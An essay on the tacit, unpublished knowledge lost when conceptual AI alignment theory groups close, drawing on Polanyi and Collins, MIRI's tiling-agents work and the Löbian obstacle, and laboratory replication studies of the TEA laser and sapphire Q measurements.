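# What Is Lost When Conceptual Alignment Research Groups Disband

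## Alignment theory groups and unwritten knowledge

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A much smaller number work on theory, usually in teams of a few people under one employer or funder, and some of the best-known of these teams have closed. Their papers and online posts are still available, but their members also know much that they never published, such as why they posed a problem one way and not another, which ideas they tried and gave up, and what made a half-finished definition look promising. Whether anyone else can recover that knowledge after a team closes depends partly on what kind of knowledge it is. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI, especially from physics and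 mathematics, where people have thought about the question for decades.

### Conceptual alignment research

Conceptual alignment research is the theoretical side of the field, which develops the concepts, definitions and mathematics needed to say what a safe advanced AI would be. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) contrasted it with applied work, in which people test ideas by experiment and adapt existing fields such as deep learning to alignment questions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes it by how people evaluate the work. They can judge some work by a number, such as how well a language model predicts text, and they judge ordinary science mostly by experiments and proofs. People judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it, with no later result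 to check their judgment against. Carlsmith's typical examples outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreements last far longer than in the empirical sciences.

Much conceptual alignment research is mathematical. One branch, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical theory of agents and their goals, reasoning and trust in other agents. Much of the argument in this branch is about whether the definitions in a theorem capture what matters about a real agent, which colleagues cannot check the way they check a proof.

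One problem in agent foundations involves a program that has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and can read its own source code and reason about it logically. To compare the options, it has to work out what would follow from taking each note. But it will take only one, and in standard logic any statement of the form "if A, then B" is true when A is false. So if the program can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, which looks like an excellent reason to take the $5. The unresolved question is what "if I took the $10" should mean for a program that can predict its own choice. Experiments on today's chatbots do little to answer this, and people who have worked on it for years disagree.

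Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that did most of the early work on agent foundations, explained how puzzles like this one relate to safety in a comment under adamShimi's post. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one would align an advanced AI, and "these dumb issues with self-reference and counterfactuals and stuff cropped up" (a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened otherwise). They wanted to resolve these issues so they could return to the sketch. Bensinger did not expect the eventual safety methods to look like decision theory, but he argued that being confused about something so basic is a sign that you are badly placed to find good methods, much as a person unsure whether a computer could play chess at all would be badly placed to design a chess program.

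Conceptual alignment research has no benchmarks to beat and produces few milestones that outsiders would recognise, which largely explains why so few people do it. In 2021 adamShimi observed that machine learning conferences and journals almost never published it, apart from workshops, which count for much less in applications for jobs and tenure. Even Ryan Carey, who argued that safety work in general was getting easier to publish, conceded that papers such as *Logical Inductors* and *AI safety via debate* were very hard to publish. Universities do not teach conceptual alignment as they do programming and data science, so there were few newcomers, and most of them had struggled alone with posts on the Alignment Forum, the field's main online venue, until they understood them. By adamShimi's account, MIRI was nearly the whole field in 2014, but by 2021 applied research had far overtaken conceptual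 research in people, papers and prestige. Those are one participant's impressions from five years ago, but Carlsmith has more recently given a similar picture, remarking that some in the field think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others think it is basically irrelevant. A team that depends on a single funder can lose all its funding if that funder changes its mind.

Three organisations or teams ended in 2024. MIRI announced in its newsletter that it would part with its Agent Foundations team at the end of June, its leaders having grown pessimistic about the work paying off in time, and that team was a theory group in the strict sense. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which did some theory and a great deal of experimental work on language models, after the co-leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. The University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity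 Institute, whose work was mostly conceptual but ranged well beyond alignment into philosophy and forecasting, and some of whose researchers ran experiments too. (A later OpenAI team has a confusingly similar name. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, its seven members moved to other teams, but OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission, so it was not a theory group.)

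### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Discussions of unwritten knowledge usually start with Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in the now-standard sense, is knowledge that guides what a person does but that the person has not put, or cannot put, into words.

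In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained why some knowledge is hard to put into words by distinguishing attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. A batter watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and misses if they look at the bat instead. A reader relies on the letters while attending to the meaning. We often cannot describe what we rely on in this way, and our performance suffers if we turn our attention to it.

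Nor does a correct description necessarily help. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. For an angle of imbalance $\alpha$ at speed $v$, the rider must steer into a curve, on the side of the imbalance, whose radius $r$ satisfies

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

To stay upright, a cyclist has to steer in a tighter curve the more the bicycle tips, and a wider one the faster it moves. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and nobody learns to ride by memorising it.

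Polanyi argued that although people teach skills, a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, and a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher could not put into words. Medical students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and what they learn is not in the textbook. He also argued that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that readers can use written knowledge only through tacit understanding. For example, someone who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive.

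A research group can try to save its knowledge by codifying it, which means writing it down so that a competent stranger can use it. But on Polanyi's view, the stranger's competence is itself largely tacit. If the community that trains such people shrinks to a few members, the documents lose much of their use.

### Collins's three kinds

Polanyi's examples mix things people cannot say with things they simply have not said. The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, admits that his earlier writings also mixed different types of tacit knowledge, and that he separated them only while drafting *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). In that book, he sorts tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective types.

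Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that stays unsaid for social reasons. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, calls it tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what you need to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". A theory team might drop a definition after a week because a colleague finds a counterexample at the whiteboard, and then publish only the definition that survived. The counterexample goes unpublished because it does not occur to the team that an outsider will begin by trying the discarded definition, not because anyone is hiding it. The topologist William Thurston describes something similar in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He writes that every field has theorems and techniques that its members accept and cite without proof, and that as a graduate student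 at Berkeley he learned which ones they were from seminars and from talking to other students.

Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Theoretical work involves less of it than building lasers does, and I would not say that the nearest equivalent fits the definition neatly.

The closest parallel in theoretical work is imperfect, because it concerns mental imagery and not muscle. Thurston holds that mathematicians think with their sense of space and movement, and that they think better about shapes they imagine as large. He also holds that they have no good built-in way of turning such an image back into a drawing, so their papers contain fewer and poorer figures than they have in their heads.

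Collective tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can have only by taking part in a community. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on a society's standards. Alignment theorists make the same sort of judgement when they decide whether a formal definition of trust, say, is close enough to the real thing to be worth proving theorems about. Newcomers often get this wrong. adamShimi admitted to once thinking the formalism was the point of the work, when its practitioners cared about the intuition and used the mathematics to clarify it.

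Collins argues that people can make relational knowledge explicit, at least a bit at a time. They can also make somatic knowledge explicit in principle, though the cyclist's formula shows that the explicit version may be no use to a learner. They cannot make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which Collins means that no series of small steps from present understanding leads to an explicit version. People still pass collective knowledge to one another through long participation.

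Collins warns that all tacit knowledge feels alike to somebody who lacks it, because the only way to get it is to spend time with a person who has it. So if a newcomer to agent foundations makes progress only after talking to a former MIRI researcher, the researcher may have known things that could have been written down but never were. Collins says this was true of much of what the laser-builders knew.

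Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, rejects the collective kind, objecting that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn such things by interacting, not that the knowledge belongs to a collective. If Turner is right, each former member of a team keeps their full share of what the team knew and can pass it on elsewhere, whereas on Collins's view some of it may depend on the group continuing to work together. But a team of five also belongs to a wider community that survives it, and it is unclear how much knowledge a group that small could hold on its own.

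### Four meanings of "lost"

When people say that a group's knowledge is lost, they may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

- Never written. No document exists. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and sketches and questions back and forth. The same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which specialists need hours or days to read. The paper survives, and the ten-minute explanation usually leaves no trace.
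- Written but private. The notes exist in a notebook or on an internal server, and outsiders may not see them. MIRI made this its policy in 2018, keeping results private unless it had a reason to publish. The owner can reverse this at any time, provided that somebody has kept the files.
- Written but no longer understood. Anyone can read the text, and nobody can do much with it. Thurston describes how this comes about: mathematicians who talk to each other can keep a set of ideas alive for years although their papers emphasise symbols and formalism, and later arrivals read those papers more literally, until the formalism crowds out the thinking behind it.
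- Held by living people whom nobody asks. Scott Garrabrant and others on MIRI's Agent Foundations team left to continue as independent researchers, so a good part of what they know is a conversation away. Legal agreements can discourage such conversations. MIRI's newsletter relayed a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox that OpenAI had barred departing employees from ever criticising the company, on pain of losing vested equity. OpenAI later told them that it would not enforce this, but a person under such terms has a reason to avoid writing a frank account of why a team failed.

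One piece of knowledge can be in several of these states at once. The reasons for abandoning an approach might sit in a private memo, in shorthand that only its author can follow, while the author is alive and willing to talk. Unwritten knowledge usually survives in someone's memory for some years, and it can be recovered as long as that person remembers it. Asking works best for relational knowledge, since a former member can answer the right question directly. It works much less well for collective knowledge. An interviewer can collect a researcher's opinions about which definitions were promising, but learning to make such judgements takes a long time working alongside people who already can.

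## What a theory group knows and does not publish

Members of a theory group learn a good deal from working together that later readers would want to know. They form opinions about which formalisms will still be useful without the simplifying assumptions. They share ways of posing a problem, which determine what questions matter and what would count as an answer. They also get a sense of when to stop working on an approach.

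Papers preserve what a theory group knows unevenly. Authors define the formalism they chose and prove things about it, but they usually leave out the formalisms they discarded, and they list a theorem's assumptions without marking which ones they hope to drop in later work. The group's framing of the problem gets about a page of introduction, written for readers who do not yet care about the problem. The group's judgement about when to abandon an approach hardly appears in print, because people seldom write papers about approaches they have given up. A later reader sees only that the papers stop, and cannot tell whether someone solved the problem, everyone gave up on it, or the one person working on it took another job.

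MIRI's work on tiling agents is a useful case because its central argument is short enough to give in full, and people close to the work later wrote about the thinking behind it.

### The tiling agents problem

An AI that can rewrite itself, or write a better AI, might produce a successor that lacks its safeguards. The name "tiling agents" comes from the goal of having the safeguards repeat from each version to the next, like tiles across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, announced a draft paper on the problem, about 20,000 words long and aimed at mathematicians. He had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff, and they had refined it with others at two MIRI workshops.

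Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a fixed formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. $T$ might be ordinary arithmetic plus a description of the agent's surroundings. For an action $b$, let $\varphi_b$ be the claim "if the agent takes action $b$, the result is safe", and let $\Box\varphi$ be the claim that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a theory containing arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs, so $\Box\varphi$ is a sentence that can appear in proofs in $T$.

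Now the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen and may be cleverer than the agent. It does know the successor's rule, so it knows that the successor will take $b$ only if $\Box\varphi_b$ holds. To approve the successor, it has to get from there to $\varphi_b$ itself. That means proving, for every action $b$ that the successor might take,

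$$\Box\varphi_b \to \varphi_b.$$

In words, if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe. This looks like the least one could ask of a theory one relies on. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it proves anyway. If the agent could prove the formula it needs for every action, $T$ would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, and the rule would forbid nothing.

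The proof of Löb's theorem is short if one already accepts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Let $T'$ be $T$ with $\neg\varphi$ ("$\varphi$ is false") added as an axiom. Since $\varphi$ is false in $T'$, and $\Box\varphi$ would imply $\varphi$, $T'$ proves $\neg\Box\varphi$, which is the claim that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. But $T$ fails to prove $\varphi$ exactly when $T'$ is consistent. So $T'$ proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. Adding $\neg\varphi$ to $T$ therefore leads to a contradiction, so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

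A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. A consistent theory $T$ cannot prove its own soundness because, by Löb's theorem, if $T$ proved $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$, it would also prove $0=1$.

The agent can get round this by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor does. Let $T_1$ be a theory $T_0$ plus, for every sentence $\varphi$, the axiom "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". An agent that uses $T_1$ can approve a successor that uses $T_0$, but that successor can only approve one that uses a theory weaker still. A designer can repeat the construction to get $T_2$, $T_3$ and so on. Starting at $T_{100}$ allows a hundred generations of successors, each reasoning in a weaker theory than its parent, before the theories run out. LessWrong's wiki entry *Tiling Agents* uses the term "Löbian obstacle" for this inability to trust a successor that reasons in the same theory.

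### Why the group used proofs

All of this is codified knowledge. Someone who knows some logic can check it in an afternoon without learning why anyone set up the problem this way. Nobody in 2013 was building AI systems that searched for a proof before each action, and the language models of 2026 don't do this either. An outsider might reasonably conclude that MIRI expected people to build advanced AI out of logic, as many researchers tried to do before neural networks became the dominant approach.

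Scott Garrabrant, who later led the agent foundations work, says that people often misrepresent MIRI in this way. In an online exchange with John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, he explained that MIRI used proof-based agents because its researchers could prove things about them, which made them the most fruitful models the group had at the time. Most people would reject such a model on seeing how little it resembled a real agent. MIRI was willing to work with it because the group cared about agency in general, and one tractable example could help locate the general theory.

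Garrabrant's account is partly second-hand. The proof-based work mostly predates his leadership, and he says the people involved had changed almost completely by then. He also says he arrived at much of the explanation by looking back at that period and trying to justify the claim that it was about agency in general. He appeals to his own memory of what he was thinking only for the later period.

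Someone else who defended MIRI's approach, in a separate forum debate, gave a different reason for using proofs. An AI that improves itself might go through a billion modifications, and it would need extreme confidence in each, because a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster per modification would add up to about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. The only way this person knew to reach that confidence was formally verified proof. On that view, a safe AI would actually use proofs, whereas on Garrabrant's view researchers study them to learn about other kinds of systems. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to salvage from the work now that neural networks dominate. The lessons might carry over to systems that never prove anything if Garrabrant is right, but if the other defender is right, they matter mainly to the extent that someone can make such systems act on proofs. Both people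 may be right about their own reasons, since a group can work on one problem for several reasons.

Such misreadings have persisted. In a more recent discussion, one person wrote that MIRI had intended to build transparent agents based on Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty. Another replied that this was wrong, and compared MIRI's researchers to someone who takes high-school physics hoping to build rockets one day and understands enough to know that they cannot start yet.

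Wentworth is a more interesting case because he and Garrabrant endorsed each other's research and thought it similar. He accepted that proof-based agents were a sensible way to assume little about what an agent is made of. But he did not think a general theory of agency had been MIRI's main objective for most of its history, because so much of the work concentrated on self-reference, the problems that arise when agents reason about themselves. For example, he doubted that the tiling models would apply well to the bacterium *E. coli*, which a general theory ought to cover. Garrabrant replied that reflection might be more central to agency than Wentworth allowed, and suggested that MIRI had perhaps been trying to understand the narrower class of "reflective agents". Wentworth thought that sounded right.

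Wentworth and Garrabrant disagreed about how discouraging MIRI's slow progress on agent foundations was, which matters for judging when to stop. Wentworth took it as weak evidence that the field is hard, because he thought MIRI had not aimed directly at the general theory. Garrabrant thought Wentworth should count it at least as heavily as if MIRI had done exactly what Wentworth was doing for half as long. He added that this was not much evidence, since on average only about four researchers at MIRI had worked publicly on agent foundations over the preceding decade. Half of that is about 20 researcher-years, less than a single university department does in a year. They could not have settled the question from the papers, and talking did not entirely settle it.

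### Repairs, and what would count as a solution

Old forum threads contain some of the repairs people tried. One critic of MIRI proposed that an AI should accept a change to itself only if the change came with a proof that it was safe. This would exclude changes that are safe but not provably safe, which the critic considered a minor loss. Someone replied that this was the obvious strategy and that MIRI's work had started from it. The Löbian obstacle arises when the change is a successor that will itself approve changes by the same rule, and has nothing to do with safe changes that lack proofs. The critic had argued at some length and still missed the problem, and the person replying allowed that MIRI might not have explained it clearly.

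Another participant proposed an escape using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite ones, and later added a note to the post saying the argument was wrong. The same person acknowledged that a related approach, in which successors lose no proof strength, was open to procrastination. An agent that has to press a button eventually can always justify leaving the job to its successor, which reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses it. Someone starting over could easily spend months rediscovering either failure.

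In 2013, Stuart Armstrong publicly suggested a different way around the obstacle when he observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason in probabilities. He did not go on to prove that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) took up his observation and sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. A reader who has only these documents cannot tell whether, in the twelve years between them, other people tried and failed, did the work privately, or never tried.

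Saying what would count as a solution is harder still. Read literally, the 2013 argument calls for a theory that an agent and its successor can share. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written shortly after MIRI closed his team, Abram Demski (2024) restated the programme more broadly, as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. A commenter asked whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski answered that it mostly did, but that an AI could preserve the properties that matter for safety and change everything else. He also worried that talk of copying would miss the main difficulty, which is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself. You cannot predict such an agent in detail, so you have to trust it on general principles, such as an understanding of its goals.

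Part of this predates 2024. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict, which they called the Vingean Principle. Demski's framing extends the question to pairs that a theory of self-modifying programs would not obviously cover. The question becomes a version of the alignment problem when a human is deciding whether to trust an AI, and corrigibility when an AI is deciding whether to trust a human. Corrigibility concerns whether an AI would let people modify it or shut it down.

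In their 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues prove a theorem that meets the definition of tiling and then explain why it is not what they want. They define trust as not preferring to modify the other agent, given the chance. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action you would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation you were in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy, a complete list of what to do in every situation, in a single calculation. Write $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$ for the policy that behaves outwardly just as $\pi$ does but involves no self-modification. The theorem assumes that the environment is fair, in the sense that a policy's expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. It follows at once that

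$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[u \mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi)],$$

where $u$ is the agent's utility, so a policy that includes self-modification is never strictly better than one without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. An agent that settles every choice in one calculation has no later decision-maker to trust, and no realistic agent could plan so far ahead.

In another version of the theory, the agent picks one action at a time, which leaves room for trust but also for coordination failures. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice was probably red, red is the better bet, and it may end up with \$5 when it could have had \$10. To prove that such an agent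 tiles, Demski and colleagues had to rule out cases like this by assumption. They say that the agent then trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", and they go on to look for assumptions that would make it reason about its own decisions more realistically.

So some authors do take a few sentences to write down their judgement of their own results. Someone who read these two theorems without that commentary could easily think the tiling problem was solved in 2025.

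### Understanding that proofs do not carry

Mathematicians face a related difficulty even when everybody agrees on what the problem is. Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative, including the slope of a tangent, the speed of something at an instant, the best linear approximation near a point, and what you see under stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembers absorbing each of these as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. The differences between them begin to disappear when a writer turns them into formal definitions, unless the writer makes a great effort to keep the original flavour. Having several such ways of thinking is probably a large part of having an intuition about a formalism. Someone who knows all seven can guess which generalisations will work more easily than someone who knows only the definition.

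Thurston's first research subject shows how a field can lose knowledge even though its theorems are in print. He quickly proved some dramatic theorems about foliations, which are, roughly, ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people began leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it. Yet he thought many interesting and probably approachable questions remained. He attributed the exodus partly to his papers, which were written in a formidable conventional style and assumed a background that few readers shared. He also thought that people in the field needed theorems of their own to get credit for, as well as a personal understanding of the subject. By 1994, he believed, few mathematicians understood anything close to the state of the art from the time when he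 worked on it. Someone who knew the field only from its journals might have taken the lull after his burst of theorems as a sign that the subject was finished.

In his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, Thurston concentrated on explaining the background. Every couple of months he sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he tried to put his real thoughts into them. Readers told him the notes were beautiful and that their seminar had just spent three weeks on one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could have explained some parts of his proof to the topologists in two minutes, but would have needed an hour's lecture to explain them to the analysts. For other parts it was the reverse. He was slow to publish proofs, which left other people room to find their own, and the field thrived. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted to learn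 his ways of thinking more than his proof.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on Thurston's memory of his own career, and the two subjects differed in many ways besides how he wrote about them. *As Thurston Says* uses his essay to criticize the habit, common in writing on mathematics education, of drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians. It also reviews empirical results showing that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Thurston himself warned that the pattern varies between fields. In geometry, documents that reflect how people think are hard to write, but he had the impression that in some more algebraic areas documents come much closer to conveying the life of the field. The Löb argument is symbolic in this way, and it survives very well on paper. The choice of problem and the standard for a solution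 survive less well, and a symbolic style of proof does little to preserve them.

Philosophers have also been slow to study this. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding* that the philosophy of mathematics has traditionally focused on what justifies a claim to knowledge, although people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding.

### Writing for people with different concepts

Most of Thurston's readers lacked his background, but as mathematicians they shared his idea of what a good question was. Alignment theorists often write for people who have a different one. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that machine-learning and alignment researchers have historically used fundamentally different ontologies, or sets of basic concepts for thinking about a subject. In the older machine-learning ontology, you specified an agent's goal by choosing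 a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. That scheme had no place for giving an AI an instruction in plain English, or for situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted both ideas, but Ngo thinks they have not worked out how these fit with the rest of what they believe.

Ngo thinks that translating alignment ideas into machine-learning terms was often laborious and sometimes left alignment researchers more confused. One of his examples is "goal misgeneralization", which is when a system learns the wrong goal from its training. The phrase implies that the system missed a correct way to generalise, but Ngo thinks the real problem is that correct generalisation is not well defined. He also thinks that a MIRI paper formalising instrumental goals (goals that would help an agent with almost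 any other aim) was much less useful than MIRI's other research. He now values one of his own papers much less because its main purpose was this kind of translation.

OpenAI's project on weak-to-strong generalization offers some support for this. In that project, a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for humans supervising an AI more capable than they are. Ngo thought the project unpromising because it stayed within machine-learning concepts. But one commenter had understood at the time that the whole point was to frame alignment in those concepts so that machine-learning researchers could contribute, and agreed that this had not worked out.

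Other evidence goes against Ngo. He concedes that expressing one idea in machine-learning terms, Owain Evans's "out-of-context reasoning", does seem to have helped people do interesting experiments, and that machine-learning researchers are good at pushing alignment researchers to be more precise. The main question is whether the alignment concepts were sound but unfamiliar, or too vague to translate. If they were vague, the objections that seemed nitpicky to alignment researchers were often fair. Ngo himself says that many concepts alignment researchers now use, including "scheming", are too vague or confused to support clear thinking. A commenter who knows that research replied that people there do not treat scheming as the simple yes-or-no matter he describes. Everyone in the discussion had only personal experience to go on.

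If Ngo is even partly right, it is risky to learn a group's framing from its most widely read papers, because those are likely to be the ones its members translated furthest. Garrabrant saw something like this at MIRI, where he thought ideas always became more about AI as they were turned into papers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent has to fit its model of the world inside that world and reason about itself as one more physical thing. The framing covers both the tiling problem and the program that has to choose between \$5 and \$10. Garrabrant believes the text did not mention AI at all until he edited it with Rob Bensinger. He also says he did not invent the framing. He arrived at it by trying to state why anyone would be interested in the problems MIRI already had, and he thinks the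 pattern he described had generated those problems. If so, it guided the work for years before anybody published it.

### A biased sample

Someone eventually wrote down all the unpublished knowledge in these examples. Garrabrant explained the proof-based agents because he disagreed with how Wentworth had characterised MIRI. Demski cleared up the confusion about copying because a commenter happened to ask. Thurston wrote his essay in response to an article whose account of his work did not match his experience. Without those prompts, readers of the papers would have no sign that anything was missing, and presumably nothing has prompted anyone to write down most of what theory groups have known. These cases therefore show that papers omit some of what theory groups know, but not how much.

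Accounts written years later are also an unrepresentative sample of what a group knew. Anything a person can write down in a paragraph years later was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, left unsaid for social reasons. Collective knowledge, which people acquire only by taking part, would hardly show up in these accounts even if it made up most of what the group knew. Later accounts also tend to make people's reasons neater than they were. Notes and drafts from the time would be a better check, because they would show the reasons people gave before they knew how the work would turn out. People who moved on to unrelated work have the least reason to write any of this down, and some of them may know best why an approach failed.

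## How research know-how passes from person to person

When people leave a theory group, they take its unwritten knowledge with them, and that knowledge outlasts the group only if someone learns it from them. Sociologists and historians have studied this kind of learning most closely in physics, by following scientists trying to copy one another's work. The clearest cases come from laboratories, because anyone can see whether a copied machine runs.

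### What laboratories could not learn from print

In 1970 Harry Collins needed a topic for his master's thesis in sociology at the University of Essex. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wandered around the university's laboratories and ended up writing about a group that was trying to replicate a new kind of laser.

This was the TEA laser ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure"), a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Gas at higher pressure gives more power, but an electric current passing through it tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. Researchers at a Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending the current across the tube in pulses too short for an arc to form. They announced the laser early in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. The laser was small, and the equipment cost only £500 to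 £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler of the two main designs could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported what happened when other people tried to build TEA lasers. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were building one, by asking at each for the names of others. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles, but he found no more. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories in some depth, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

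Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, often repeatedly, or had sent someone to work there. Collins counted twelve main transfers of information between laboratories, four of which involved a person moving for a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. Everyone who passed on the skill had already built a working laser. Interviewees twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

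Some of the difficulty in passing on know-how was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities saw one another as competitors, and some of their scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the know-how they needed.

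Secrecy explains only some of the failures, because the people giving help often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, the metal parts between which the current passes, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet a third group had filed theirs roughly to shape using templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that communication between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. In another case, a laser's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone at the time thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience.

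Collins did not claim that nobody could build the laser from print. Two laboratories in Britain and France were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced design, so independent invention was clearly possible. He also conceded that his case probably suited his argument unusually well, since the field was new and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus.

He later found a more extreme case in the measurement of sapphire. The quality factor, or $Q$, of a material describes how slowly it stops ringing after someone strikes it. For a crystal that vibrates at frequency $f$,

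$$Q = \pi f \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured values of $Q$ in sapphire up to $4\times10^8$. At 40,000 vibrations per second, roughly the frequency of the crystals they used, that makes $\tau$ about 53 minutes. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. But until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about $5\times10^7$, which makes $\tau$ less than 7 minutes, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

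*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group at Glasgow University learned to measure a high $Q$ in sapphire. In 1998 they spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week with them. Neither visit produced a high $Q$. Checkhov returned in June 1999, and after about 90 hours in the laboratory over eight days they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

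Collins used the case to sort the knowledge that scientists pass to each other by personal contact into five kinds.

- Concealed knowledge, which people keep back on purpose or which journals have no room for.
- Mismatched salience, where neither side realises what the other needs to hear. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the apparatus for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov halved this by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement, which allowed many more attempts.
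- Ostensive knowledge, which people can show by pointing or demonstrating but cannot convey in words or pictures. The crystal hung in a loop of thread that needed a little grease, and there is no vocabulary for exactly how much. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.
- Unrecognised knowledge, where someone does a thing the right way without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without noticing either.
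- Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge, such as a native speaker's ability to form acceptable sentences. Collins found none of this passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of physics.

All but the last would count as relational knowledge, one of the three kinds in his later scheme, and some of it was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentioned pork fat and included a diagram with a very short thread, which later proved helpful. A reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic.

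The visits also gave the Glasgow group a reason to keep trying. After the first exchange, they spent three weeks on a crystal that Checkhov had left with them, tried 20 ways of suspending it, and got no higher than $2\times10^7$. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that if this had happened with a paranormal claim, people would have taken it almost as disproof. The Glasgow physicists still believed Checkhov because they had seen how carefully he worked. Someone trying to rebuild an abandoned piece of theory has a similar problem, because when they can't get an argument to work, they cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or they have missed something. Collins suggested that scientists could help strangers to persevere by reporting how hard a result was to get, for instance by saying that it took 17 months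 and about 165 runs the first time and takes about seven runs now. Theorists could do this with almost no effort.

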